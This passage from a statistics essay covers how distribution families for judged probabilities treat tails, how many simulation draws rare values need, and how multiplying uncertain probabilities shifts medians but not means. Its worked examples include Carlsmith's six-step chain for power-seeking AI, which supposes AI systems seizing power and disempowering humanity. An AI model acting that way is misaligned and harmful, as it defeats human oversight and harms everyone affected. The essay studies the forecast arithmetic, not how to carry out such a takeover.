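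Speirs-Bridge, Hemming and their colleagues tested interview formats by asking experts about quantities on their usual scales, so their results cannot show whether experts' uncertainty about a probability is closer to symmetrical in log-odds or in percentage points. An analyst can still check one expert at a time. The fitted distribution for the running example gives a 12% chance that the probability is below 2% and a 6% chance that it is between 9% and 11%. The interviewer can ask the expert which of the two bands she would rather bet on. If she chooses the band around 10%, her "most likely" value was a peak on the ordinary scale, and the analyst should not have entered it as the median.

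## How much probability each family leaves near zero and one

Bets on narrow bands can show that a fitted curve has the wrong peak, but the four families differ much more near the ends of the interval. Few experts have clear opinions there, and small differences in a formula change probabilities by factors of ten or more.

### How fast the probability runs out

For a beta distribution, the chance of a value below some small number ε is the area under the density from 0 to ε. In that range 1 − p is almost exactly 1, so the factor (1 − p)^(β−1) drops out and the density is close to p^(α−1)/B(α, β). Integrating gives

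P(p < ε) ≈ ε^α / (α B(α, β))

Under a beta distribution, the chance of a value below a small ε shrinks as ε^α, so making ε ten times smaller divides the chance by about 10^α. The parameter β affects the constant in front but not the rate. Near one, the chance of a value above 1 − ε shrinks as ε^β, and α affects only the constant.

For a triangular distribution with minimum 0, mode m and maximum b, the probability below ε is ε²/(bm) when ε is below the mode, so reducing ε tenfold divides that probability by 100. A PERT distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 is a beta distribution with α = 1 + 4m, so the same reduction divides its probability by about 10^(1+4m) when ε is small.

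| Distribution | Chance of a value below ε shrinks as | Divisor when ε becomes ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Beta, α = ½ | √ε | 3.2 |
| Beta, α = 1 | ε | 10 |
| PERT from 0 to 1, mode 10% | ε^1.4 | 25 |
| Triangular from 0, mode above 0 | ε² | 100 |
| PERT from 0 to 1, mode 50% | ε³ | 1,000 |

The PERT distribution can put more probability than the triangular near the end closer to the mode, despite its reputation for thin ends. On the interval from 0 to 1, this happens near zero whenever the mode is below 25%. In the running example, the chance of a value within one percentage point of the minimum is 1.1% under the PERT distribution and 0.2% under the triangular.

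Under the logit-normal, each tenfold cut in the threshold near zero divides the probability below it by a larger number. With the running example's fit, the chance of a value below 10% is 50%, below 1% it is 5%, below 0.1% it is 0.06%, and below 0.01% it is less than one in a million. The successive divisors are 10, 81 and about 820. Aguilar, Kohns and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Proximal R2 Priors for Structured Variance Allocation*, while studying how to divide up the variance in a regression model. Beta densities follow a power law near zero, but no finite power describes the logistic-normal.

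They also show that every negative moment of the logistic-normal is finite, including the average of 1/p. If an event has probability p on each trial, 1/p is the expected number of trials until it first happens. The logit-normal fitted to the running example gives an average wait of 27 trials. Under Beta(1, 6.6) the average is infinite, as it is for every beta distribution with α of 1 or less. A simulation would still give a finite average, but it would jump whenever a new draw landed unusually close to zero.

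### The same tails in log-odds

For small probabilities, p is nearly e^x, where x is the log-odds. The beta's ε^α then becomes e^(αx), an exponential tail. Lee, Zito and colleagues (2024), in *Logistic-Beta Processes for Dependent Random Probabilities with Beta Marginals*, give the full density of the log-odds of a beta-distributed probability:

f(x) = (1/(1 + e^(−x)))^α (e^(−x)/(1 + e^(−x)))^β / B(α, β)

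If a probability follows a beta distribution with parameters α and β, its log-odds x follow the type IV generalized logistic distribution, also called the logistic-beta. The left tail shrinks as e^(αx) and the right tail as e^(−βx). When α and β are both 1, the probability is uniform and its log-odds follow the standard logistic distribution.

On the logit scale, the logit-normal becomes a normal curve, proportional to exp(−(x − μ)²/(2σ²)), so the logarithm of its density is a parabola that falls ever more steeply away from the centre. The logarithm of the beta's density has nearly straight tails on this scale. The parabola therefore always ends up below the beta's tails, although this may happen too far out to matter.

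By Lee and colleagues' formulas for the mean and variance, the log-odds of Beta(1, 6.6) have a mean of −2.39 and a standard deviation of 1.34. The logit-normal's log-odds have a larger standard deviation, 1.46, but the beta puts about ten times as much probability below 0.1%.

### The running example

The table compares the four distributions. The beta has the expert's 10% as its median, and the logit-normal has her 1%, 10% and 55% as its 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles.

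| Distribution | Mean | Below 0.1% | Below 1% | Above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangular | 22.0% | 0 | 0 | 1.0% |
| PERT | 16.0% | 0 | 0 | 0.01% |
| Beta(1, 6.6) | 13.2% | 0.66% | 6.4% | 1.0% |
| Logit-normal | 16.5% | 0.06% | 5.0% | 6.6% |

The triangular and PERT distributions have no probability below 0.1% because their minimum is 1%. If the minimum is lowered to 0, the triangular has 0.002% of its probability below 0.1%, and the PERT has 0.016%.

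The beta puts eleven times as much probability below 0.1% as the logit-normal does, but the logit-normal puts six times as much above 50%. The beta's upper tail is thin because β is 6.6, so moving a threshold ten times closer to 1 divides the chance of exceeding it by about 4 million. The chance of a value above 90% is 1 in 4 million under the beta and about 1 in 800 under the logit-normal.

Some of this depends on which beta the analyst fitted. Beta(1.9, 9.0), which peaks at 10%, leaves only 0.008% of its probability below 0.1%, less than the logit-normal does. The two leave the same probability, roughly one in a million, below about 0.01%, and the beta leaves more below smaller values.

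### Whether the logit-normal has heavy tails

Analysts often treat the logit-normal as the wide-tailed choice. The documentation for PreliZ, a package that helps people choose distributions, labels it "Heavy-tailed" (*Logit-Normal Distribution*). *Logistic regression models* (2025) compares a normal curve on the log-odds with a standard logistic curve of the same variance and describes the normal's tails as heavier.

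A flat distribution becomes a standard logistic on the logit scale. The matching logit-normal has a higher density than the flat distribution for probabilities between about 78% and 98.7%, and between the mirror-image values at the low end. Closer to zero and one, where the difference is hard to see in a plot, its density is lower, and the gap grows quickly. The flat distribution puts 0.1% of its probability below 0.1%, while the logit-normal puts only 0.007% there. *Default Bayesian analysis for multi-way tables* (2011) notes that a normal prior has thinner tails than the logistic likelihood, a mismatch widely known to make the conclusions less robust.

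The logit-normal's reputation probably comes from rare events, where the upper tail gets most of the attention. In the nuclear pump example, the logit-normal gave high failure rates much more probability than Beta(0.498, 498) did, but the beta gave more to very low rates. The beta puts a 2.6% chance on a failure rate below one in a million attempts, while the logit-normal from that example, with μ = −7.7 and σ = 1.3, puts the chance at about 1.3 in a million.

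### Heavier tails on the log-odds scale

An analyst who wants heavy tails in both directions can replace the normal curve on the log-odds with a logistic or a Student's t. Lowering the degrees of freedom of the Student's t makes its tails heavier, and with 1 degree of freedom it is the Cauchy distribution. *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression* (2015) compares the normal, the Cauchy and, as a compromise between them, a Student's t with 7 degrees of freedom.

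All of these can match the running example's three percentiles exactly. The logistic version then puts 0.31% of its probability below 0.1%, and the Student's t with 7 degrees of freedom puts 0.37% there, compared with 0.06% for the normal. The logistic and t versions have means of 16.2% and 16.3%, so the probability to bet on hardly changes. The Cauchy version puts 2.6% of its probability below 0.1% and 2.7% above 90%, and its mean falls to 14.9%. It also gives a 1% chance that the probability is below one in a million, which the expert probably does not believe.

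The result also depends on which percentiles the analyst matches. *Heavy tailed priors* (Fúquene and Betancourt Canizales, 2011) matches the normal and the Cauchy at their quartiles. Doing the same here would raise the probability that the Cauchy puts below 0.1% to 6.6%. A 2015 post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *cauchy priors for logistic regression coefficients*, no longer recommends the Cauchy as a first choice for regression coefficients, because very large coefficients are rarely expected. The logistic or the Student's t seems a more reasonable default for a judged probability too.

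Experts can't choose between the families by introspection. Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi (2009), in *A Case for Robust Bayesian Priors with Applications to Clinical Trials*, point out that people may know a lot about a distribution's centre and spread but very little about its tails. The three researchers find it hard to imagine anyone claiming that their beliefs follow a normal curve rather than a Student's t with six degrees of freedom.

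### When the tails matter

For a bet on a single event, the lower tail hardly matters. Raising every value of Beta(1, 6.6) below 0.1% to 0.1% would increase the mean by less than 0.001 percentage points. The upper tail matters more, especially under the logit-normal, where values above 50% have 6.6% of the probability but contribute about 4.2 of the 16.5 percentage points in the mean. Under the beta, they contribute 0.6 of 13.2 points. An analyst who needs only an expected loss should therefore ask the expert about high values rather than values near zero.

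The lower tail matters when the result is a low percentile or when the model divides by the probability, as in the waiting-time example. It can also shift the median when the model multiplies several such inputs together. The beta and the logit-normal have similar 5th percentiles, 0.8% and 1.0%, but their 1st percentiles are 0.15% and 0.37%, and their 0.1th percentiles differ by a factor of eight. The triangular and PERT distributions have 1st percentiles of 3.2% and 2.0%, which mainly reflect the minimum the analyst entered.

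Tails also matter when later evidence contradicts the original judgment. Fúquene and colleagues adapt a textbook trial of a drug with an expected response rate of about 20%, which they describe with Beta(3, 12). When 16 of 20 patients respond, the distribution becomes Beta(19, 16), with a mean of 54%, well below the 80% observed. A logit-normal with the original beta's mean and standard deviation on the log-odds gives 60%. A Cauchy with the same centre, and that standard deviation as its scale, gives 76.5%, close to the 77.3% from a flat prior. Whether 54% or 76.5% is more sensible depends on how good the reasons for expecting 20% were. A one-off event will have no such trial, so this consideration does not apply.

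### How many draws a simulation needs

A simulation estimates the chance of a rare value by counting how many draws land there. If the true chance is q and the analyst makes N draws, the standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of q, is

√((1 − q)/(qN))

*Safe Start* (2026), a paper on decisions under extreme risks, notes that the required number of draws grows very large as q approaches zero. *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) gives the rule of thumb N = 1/(qδ²) for a relative error of δ. The table applies this formula to the running example with a relative error of 10%.

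| Range of values | Chance | Average number of draws per hit | Draws for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit-normal, above 50% | 6.6% | 15 | 1,400 |
| Beta(1, 6.6), below 0.1% | 0.66% | 150 | 15,000 |
| Logit-normal, below 0.1% | 0.06% | 1,600 | 160,000 |
| PERT, above 50% | 0.01% | 9,600 | 960,000 |
| Logit-normal, below 0.01% | 0.8 in a million | 1.3 million | 130 million |

The modelling program Analytica uses 1,000 draws by default, according to its *Selecting the Sample Size*. With that many draws from the logit-normal, there is a 54% chance that none falls below 0.1%. The estimated probability of a value below 0.1% would then be zero, and an analyst could mistake this for a property of the distribution. *Stochastic Simulation and Monte Carlo Method* (2025) shows the same problem in an exercise that estimates a normal distribution's tail probability of about 3.4 in a million.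 The relative error is 100%, as it is whenever no draw reaches the tail.

Percentiles need fewer draws. Vose Software's *How many Monte Carlo samples are enough?* explains that each draw falls below the true percentile with a known probability, so the analyst can calculate the likely error in advance. For the logit-normal's 5th percentile, which is exactly 1%, 1,000 draws will usually give an estimate between 0.8% and 1.2%, and 10,000 draws will usually give one between 0.94% and 1.06%. EPA (2014), the US environmental regulator, asks that reports on its probabilistic risk assessments discuss the numerical stability of both the centre and the upper tail of the results. Running the simulation several times with different random numbers is an easy way to check this stability.

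For a single input, the analyst can calculate the tail probability from the formula without simulation. For a whole model, drawing more often from the tail saves a great deal of computing. For example, the analyst could take half of 10,000 draws from the part of the logit-normal below 0.1% and half from the rest, then weight the average outputs of the two halves by 0.06% and 99.94%. The tail then gets 5,000 draws instead of about six, and the weights keep the overall average correct.

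## Multiplying several uncertain probabilities

Low values matter more when a model multiplies several uncertain probabilities, because no later step can make up for a low one. Forecasters of AI risk often use a risk-decomposition chain, in which they break a disaster into steps, estimate the probability of each step given the earlier ones, and multiply the results. If an analyst replaces each number with a distribution that has the same mean, and the uncertainties are independent, the mean of the product stays the same but the median can fall substantially. In 2022, forecasters disagreed about whether this fall meant that AI was less dangerous than they had thought.

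### Carlsmith's six steps

The chain in that dispute came from Carlsmith's (2021) report on AI systems that seek power over people, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He considered systems that make and carry out plans, understand how gaining power would affect those plans, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science or hacking. He gave each step a probability of happening by 2070, assuming the earlier steps had happened.

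| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
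| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

These estimates are from 2021. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the steps. He had always described the numbers as unstable. He got a total of about 1% with low estimates for every step and about 40% with high estimates.

He also listed ways a long chain can mislead. People may not fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened when they estimate the next one. They may hesitate to give a step a very high probability, so that every extra step lowers the total. And the catastrophe could happen even if one step did not. As a partial check, he rewrote the argument in three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He doubted that this removed much bias, because he was already used to thinking in six steps.

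### The mean of a product

Suppose that one input takes the values x₁, x₂, … with probabilities u₁, u₂, …, and a second takes the values y₁, y₂, … with probabilities v₁, v₂, …. If the two are independent, the probability of drawing xᵢ and yⱼ together is uᵢvⱼ. The mean of the product is therefore

Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢvⱼxᵢyⱼ = (Σᵢ uᵢxᵢ)(Σⱼ vⱼyⱼ)

which is the product of the two means. A third input multiplies the result by its own mean, and so on. For smooth densities, integrals replace the sums.

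Independence here means that the analyst's error about one step is unrelated to her error about the next. The events themselves can depend heavily on each other, since each probability in the chain is conditional on the earlier steps having occurred.

The mean is the probability to use for a single event, so if the inputs are independent, the choice of family affects the probability of the catastrophe only through each input's mean. The next table multiplies six inputs that each have a mean of 0.6. The geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n values, is a common way to describe a typical draw.

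| Each of the six inputs | Mean of the product | Median | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.6 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Beta(30, 20), a narrow peak | 4.7% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Beta(3, 2), a broad peak | 4.7% | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| Beta(0.6, 0.4), U-shaped | 4.7% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The geometric mean falls because low draws reduce a product more than high draws raise it. An input that is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9 has a mean of 0.6, but its geometric mean is √(0.3 × 0.9), or 0.52. With the U-shaped inputs, most simulated products are close to zero, and a few large ones keep the mean at 4.7%.

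The means of the inputs still matter, and multiplying them magnifies their differences. Suppose a disaster needs three steps, and the expert in the running example gives the same three numbers for each. The overall probability is 1.1% with the triangular distribution, 0.41% with the PERT, 0.45% with the logit-normal and 0.23% with Beta(1, 6.6). The largest is almost five times the smallest, although the largest input mean is less than twice the smallest. If all four distributions had the same mean, the overall probabilities would agree.

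### When the steps move together

If the uncertainties are related, the mean of the product of two inputs has an extra term:

E(xy) = E(x)E(y) + cov(x, y)

The covariance, cov(x, y), is positive when high values of one input tend to come with high values of the other. The steps in Carlsmith's chain probably have positive covariances. For example, if AI systems turn out to be very hard to control, the probabilities of the third, fourth and fifth steps are all higher than expected.

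In the extreme case, all six inputs are the same unknown number. The mean of the product is then 13% with Beta(3, 2) and 32% with the U-shaped Beta(0.6, 0.4). The shape of the distribution now matters even though the input means are equal, because the mean of p⁶ depends on how much probability lies near 1.

Updating the beta distribution after each step gives the same 13%. The first step has a probability of 3/5, or 60%. If it happens, the distribution becomes Beta(4, 2), and the second step has a probability of 4/6, or 67%. The remaining steps have probabilities of 71%, 75%, 78% and 80%, and the six numbers multiply to 13%. A forecaster who forgets to update leaves every step at 60% and gets 4.7%, which is the first of Carlsmith's worries. The calculation also shows that one person's probabilities need no correction for dependence if each is properly conditioned on the earlier steps, although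 a simulation that draws the six inputs separately does need one.

Dependence between the inputs also widens the range of the product. With six independent Beta(3, 2) inputs, 90% of the products lie between about 0.5% and 13%. If the six are perfectly correlated, the range is 0.02% to 54%. Carlsmith tried drawing each step's probability from a distribution, which gave a narrower range than his 1% to 40%, but he noted that this misses some of the correlations.

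### The Fermi paradox

The method behind the 2022 dispute came from astronomy. The physicist Enrico Fermi asked why we see no sign of other civilizations when the galaxy has so many stars. Estimates of how many to expect usually start from the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, such as the rate of star formation, the fraction of habitable planets that develop life, and how long a detectable civilization lasts.

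In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argued that the paradox comes from using a single number for each factor. In their simplified example, nine factors multiply to give the chance that intelligent life arises at a star, and each could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using 0.1 for each factor gives one chance in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 with intelligent life on average, and the chance of it having none would be about 4 in 10⁴⁴. When they instead drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy was empty 21% of the time.

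The mean number of stars with intelligent life is 100 in both calculations, because the mean of a product of independent inputs is the product of their means. But the median in the second is only about 9, and some draws are far below 1. If N is the expected number for a given draw, the chance of an empty galaxy in that draw is close to e^(−N), and the overall chance is the average of e^(−N) over the draws. That average depends heavily on how often N is small, so it can't be calculated from the mean of N alone.

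They then applied the idea to published estimates of the factors in the Drake equation. They picked one estimate of each factor at random, multiplied the picks to get what they call a synthetic point estimate, and repeated this many times. The mean was 53 million civilizations and the median was 100, but 30% of the results were below 1. Someone who takes the published estimates seriously should therefore not be very surprised to find the galaxy empty.

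### A survey of 42 people

In 2022 a health economist who posts as Froolow applied this method to Carlsmith's chain in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund. The Future Fund, a philanthropic funder, put the probability of catastrophe at 15% if someone builds AGI. Froolow found eleven sets of estimates, Carlsmith's own and those of ten reviewers who kept his structure, but none matched the Future Fund's question. Froolow therefore surveyed readers of online forums where people discuss AI risk. The survey assumed that someone builds AGI and added a step to exclude deliberate misuse.

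| Step, given the earlier ones | All 42 respondents | 14 self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Safe systems are at first much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI gets the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| AGI goes on to disempower nearly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
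| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Answer to a direct question about the total | 23.2% | 39.1% |

Each average is a geometric mean of odds, converted back to a probability. Since 0% and 100% have no finite log-odds, Froolow replaced them with 1% and 99%. The experts' higher total comes mostly from the fifth step, on whether people could still stop a misbehaving system.

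Froolow then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one picked a respondent at random for each of the six questions and multiplied their answers. About half of the results were below 3%, while about 5% of them were 50% or more. The geometric mean of their odds corresponded to a probability of 1.6%, less than a tenth of 18.7%. Froolow concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, and that forecasters had overestimated it because they ignored the uncertainty in each step.

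The essay explains the drop with four draws of 60% and one of 10%, which multiply to 1.3%. Even a sixth draw of 100% would leave the product at 1.3%.

This explanation is correct for a typical simulation but not for the mean. For example, a chain might have two steps, each equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 50% for each step, and 50% × 50% is 25%. The four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their ordinary average is also 25%, but the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of 12.5%. So the total falls only when the analyst takes the geometric mean of the products' odds.

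The survey shows the same pattern. The ordinary mean of the simulated totals was 9.65%. After a critic pointed out that this should match the product of the six ordinary means, Froolow calculated that product as 9.74%. Froolow attributed the difference to missing answers, though 5,000 random draws would produce an error of that size anyway. Froolow also agreed that the drop from 18.7% to 1.6% compares two procedures. The first figure comes from averaging the answers to each question and then multiplying, and the second from multiplying and then averaging. The essay used the first procedure because other forecasters, including Carlsmith, implicitly work that way.

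### Which average to bet on

Critics of the essay mainly objected to the use of 1.6% as a probability. Suppose an event's probability is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The ordinary mean is 25%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 9%. A bet that pays $80 if the event happens and costs $20 if it does not is worth taking at any probability above 20%. Over many such cases, accepting the bet gains an average of $5 each time, but a person who relies on the 9% turns it down.

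The essay's own results rule out 1.6% as the probability of catastrophe in the same way. If 5% of the simulated worlds have a risk of at least 50%, those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to it.

The Fermi paradox does not support the 1.6% either. It concerns how likely the galaxy is to be empty, which can't be determined from the mean number of civilizations. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* uses an example from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which God flips a coin and creates either ten billion civilizations or none. The average, five billion, is useless for predicting whether we will see any. But if the coin decides whether the risk of catastrophe is 3% or 33%, the chance of a catastrophe is the average, 18%.

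The case for geometric means is stronger when combining forecasts from different people. If three experts answer 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the ordinary average is 3.7%, while the geometric mean of their odds is about 1%. Several of the essay's critics accepted that the geometric mean of odds is a sensible default for pooling experts who have thought equally hard, but argued that averaging over one's own uncertainty is a separate task that calls for the ordinary mean.

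Froolow replied that either average can be defended, and the choice depends on whether the simulated totals are more like forecasts or possible outcomes. Froolow had a weak preference for the geometric mean of odds but thought that no single number could replace the full distribution. One difficulty with treating the totals as forecasts is that each combines answers from up to six people, none of whom gave that total and all of whom might reject it.

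The table gives the results of six ways of processing the same survey.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Take the geometric mean of odds for each question, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then take the ordinary mean | 17.3% |
| Take the ordinary mean for each question, then multiply | 9.7% |
| Mix answers at random, multiply, then take the ordinary mean | 9.7% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then take the geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |
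| Mix answers at random, multiply, then take the geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |

The second row gives the probability for someone who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right, and it is close to the Future Fund's 15%. The gap between the second and fourth rows comes from mixing the answers, which assumes that a person's answer to one question is unrelated to their answers to the others.

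Froolow worried most about that assumption, calling the method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". In the survey, Froolow found more positive correlations than chance would produce, mainly involving the step about how hard safe systems are to build. Froolow estimated that mixing the answers might halve the result, and thought this tolerable when the uncertainty covers a factor of ten or more. But a factor of two matters to a funder that had said a figure of 3% would change its plans.

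Suppose one respondent answers 10% to all six questions and another answers 99%. Their totals are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If each answer is instead drawn at random from either respondent, the average total falls to 2.6%, because most of the mixed chains contain at least one 10%, even though the second respondent never gave that answer. Froolow thought the geometric mean of odds for the two original totals, which gives 0.4%, was a better summary than 47%, because 47% barely reflects the first respondent's confidence.

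### What the spread between respondents measures

Froolow treated the simulated totals as possible worlds, some safe and some dangerous. This works only if differences between respondents correspond to uncertain facts about the world. But respondents gave a single number for each step, which leaves out most of what they were uncertain about.

One critic compared two imaginary respondents. The first thinks survival depends on something like a coin toss in 2040. The second thinks AI is equally likely to be easy to control, giving us a 99% chance of surviving, or hard to control, giving us a 1% chance. Both put the risk at 50%. If everyone in the survey resembled the second respondent, they would all believe that the world is either very safe or very dangerous, but the simulation would show only worlds with a risk of 50%. The spread in the simulation measures how much people disagree, which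 may be more or less than the uncertainty of any one of them. The essay partly acknowledges this problem, listing as a weakness that some respondents had two-peaked beliefs and no way to report them.

Froolow replied that a distribution can still matter for decisions. Suppose a home buyer hears that houses in the area have a 10% chance of fire each year. A builder then explains that one bad electrician wired some of the houses, which have a 50% chance, while the rest have about 1%. The buyer should find out who wired the house. Froolow argued that funders should likewise spend more on finding out whether the risk from AI is high or low, because the two cases call for different plans.

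This argument is sound for houses because the buyer can identify the electrician. That meets Pearl's condition for a meaningful distribution over a probability, which is that each value corresponds to some circumstance we could learn about. The survey identifies no such circumstance. Any 10% risk can be split into equal chances of 1% and 19%, or into a 10% chance of 99.1% and a 90% chance of 0.1%, and the splits suggest different plans. Froolow acknowledged that a decision about what to do would need a different model.

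Even as a measure of disagreement, the 1.6% depends on a small number of answers. Ten of the 42 respondents gave all 19 of the answers below 10%. In the simulations, at least 37% of the mixed chains would contain such an answer, compared with 24% of the real respondents. When a critic asked about outliers, Froolow trimmed the extreme answers, including the lowest tenth, and the geometric mean rose to about 7%. The ordinary mean is much less sensitive to very low answers, because a total of 0.1% adds almost as little to it as a total of 0.01%.

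In the essay's other checks, 35% to 40% of the simulated worlds fell below 3%, instead of half, when the simulation used only the experts' answers, or adjusted versions of the estimates by Carlsmith and his reviewers. Changing Carlsmith's figures by at most 1% produced almost no spread. These results confirm that wide disagreement causes the skew, which no critic had denied.

Almost everyone in the survey put the risk above 1.6%. Froolow compared them to the astronomers who overestimated the number of civilizations because they overlooked a subtle statistical point. The comparison fails because the astronomers were answering a question about how often the number is close to zero, while the respondents were answering one about a mean.

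### One chain or several

Multiplying six probabilities assumes that a catastrophe needs all six steps. Carlsmith treated his total as a lower limit for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI, because some could happen without one of the steps. For example, people might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive. He would have added one or two percentage points for such cases.

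Some critics thought this correction was much too small. They argued that a survey makes the problem worse, because people who are unsure about a conditional probability tend to answer close to 50% and do not always assume that the earlier steps have happened. Six answers of exactly 50% multiply to 1.6%, which is also the essay's headline figure.

Others, such as Nate Soares, a researcher who is pessimistic about AI, have argued for the opposite chain, in which humanity survives only if several things all go right. If there are six of them, and the probability of each follows Beta(3, 2), the mean chance of survival is 4.7% and the median is 3.3%. The median risk of catastrophe is therefore 96.7%, up from 95.3% when each probability is fixed at 0.6. More uncertainty makes the typical simulated world look more dangerous in this chain, but safer in Carlsmith's. It doesn't change the mean in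 either chain, which is a good reason to distrust any conclusion that depends on the median. Which chain is right depends on how AI will develop, and no choice of distribution can settle that.

Froolow answered that a good model multiplies probabilities when all the events must happen and adds them when there are several routes. Froolow added that people who see many routes to catastrophe should publish a model of them. Carlsmith's was the only complete model the search had found. Froolow also tested a four-step version, which produced fewer extremely low totals but about the same geometric mean. After the discussion, Froolow accepted that the conclusions applied only to the kind of catastrophe in the contest, an AGI that escapes human control, and that uncertainty about the model's structure needed separate work.

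The essay lists as a weakness that its chain describes a single AGI, though people may build many. This could change the total a lot. If each of ten systems independently had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 40%. If the ten share one unknown probability with a mean of 5%, the chance depends on the distribution of that probability, because a first system that causes no catastrophe is evidence that the later ones are safer too. For Beta(0.5, 9.5), the chance is about 31%.

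### Carlsmith's chain in Analytica

A later model of the same chain, built in the program Analytica, gives the probability of each step a logit-normal distribution. Open Philanthropy, the funder where Carlsmith worked, had asked other researchers to review his report and give their own probabilities. Each distribution's spread in log-odds matches the spread of the reviewers' answers for that step. The user chooses whose estimates to use as the medians, and the program draws the six probabilities independently. Some reviewers had declined to give numbers for every step because they did not accept the decomposition.

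The modellers describe the result as a distribution over opinions. By their fit, half of experts would put the risk below 1% and a tenth would put it above 15%, whereas the median among the reviewers themselves was about 9%. One likely reason for the gap is that the program draws each step independently, so most chains include at least one low answer. If the same reviewers gave the high answers at every step, the median of their totals would equal the product of the six medians.

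The modellers also varied the spread around Carlsmith's own estimates. With no spread, the total probability is 5%. As the spread grew, the median fell to about 0.75%, while the mean declined only slightly. They concluded that the fall in risk was an illusion, because the mean gives the probability of a catastrophe.

The slight decline occurs because the modellers held the median of each step fixed, and widening a logit-normal distribution around a fixed median moves its mean towards 50%. Four of Carlsmith's six probabilities are above 50%, so their means fall, and the two at 40% rise too little to compensate. A standard deviation of 1 in the log-odds of every step lowers the mean total from 5.1% to about 4.8%, and a standard deviation of 2 lowers it to 4.1%. If the modellers had held the means fixed instead, the total would have stayed at 5.1%. An analyst who adds uncertainty to someone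 else's point estimates therefore has to decide whether each estimate was a median or a mean. The mean is the better reading of Carlsmith's figures, because they were probabilities that he would multiply and act on.

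## Fractions of research automated

Many models of AI progress divide by 1 − f, where f is the fraction of AI research that AI systems do without people. When f is close to 1, a small change in f causes a large change in the result, so the mean result depends heavily on how much probability the analyst puts near 1. By contrast, a risk-decomposition chain multiplies its inputs, so if they are independent, its mean depends only on their means.

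### From a fraction to a speed-up

Suppose a project takes a team 100 days. AI then takes over tasks that used to fill 75 of those days and finishes them instantly. People still need 25 days for the rest, so the project goes four times as fast. In general,

speed-up = 1/(1 − f) = 1 + f/(1 − f)

The last term is the odds of f, so the speed-up is one plus the odds. The formula is the limiting case of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. Thomas Kwa uses this form in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note for METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do.

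Raising f, the fraction of research automated, from 90% to 99% increases the speed-up from 10 to 100, while raising it from 0 to 9% increases the speed-up only from 1 to 1.1. Because the speed-up grows faster at higher f, uncertainty about f raises the average speed-up. If f is equally likely to be 50% or 99%, the speed-up is equally likely to be 2 or 100, and its average is 51. If f were fixed at its mean of 74.5%, the speed-up would be 3.9.

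### The average speed-up under each family

In the table, f ranges from 0 to 1 with a central value of 75%, which is the mode for the triangular and PERT distributions and the median for the logit-normal (σ = 1). The uniform distribution, which has no peak, is included for comparison. The last column gives the average time needed for work that would take people ten years on their own.

| Distribution of f | Mean of f | Median speed-up | Average speed-up | Average time for ten years of work |
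|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 75% | 75% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 years |
| Triangular | 58% | 2.6 | 3.7 | 4.2 years |
| PERT | 67% | 3.2 | 5.0 | 3.3 years |
| Logit-normal | 71% | 4.0 | 5.9 | 2.9 years |
| Uniform | 50% | 2.0 | Infinite | 5.0 years |

For a beta distribution, the average speed-up is

(α + β − 1)/(β − 1)

if β is above 1, and infinite otherwise. The chance that f lies within ε of 1 shrinks as ε^β, and the average stays finite only if that chance shrinks faster than ε itself. The uniform distribution is Beta(1, 1), so it just fails. A PERT distribution on the whole range passes whenever its mode is below 1, because its β is then above 1.

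Matching the means does not remove the difference here, although it would in a chain. Beta(30, 10), Beta(6, 2) and Beta(3, 1) all have a mean of 75%, but their average speed-ups are 4.3, 7 and infinity.

The logit-normal distribution always gives a finite average, 1 + e^(μ + σ²/2), but this average grows quickly with the spread. Raising σ from 1 to 2 in the example takes it from 5.9 to 23. A Student's t distribution on the log-odds is a reasonable choice for a judged probability, but here it gives an infinite average, whatever its degrees of freedom.

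A simulated average is always finite, even when the true average is infinite, as it was for the waiting times under Beta(1, 6.6). With a uniform f, the average speed-up is typically about 9 over 1,000 draws and about 16 over a million. The problem is milder for the triangular and PERT distributions in the table, which give the speed-up a finite average. Its variance is still infinite, though, so one extreme draw can noticeably shift the simulated average.

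An analyst might cut the range of f off just below 1. For a uniform f, the average of 1/(1 − f) is then 4.7 if the maximum is 99%, 6.9 if it is 99.9% and 9.2 if it is 99.99%. Each extra nine adds about 2.3, and few experts could say which maximum they believe is right.

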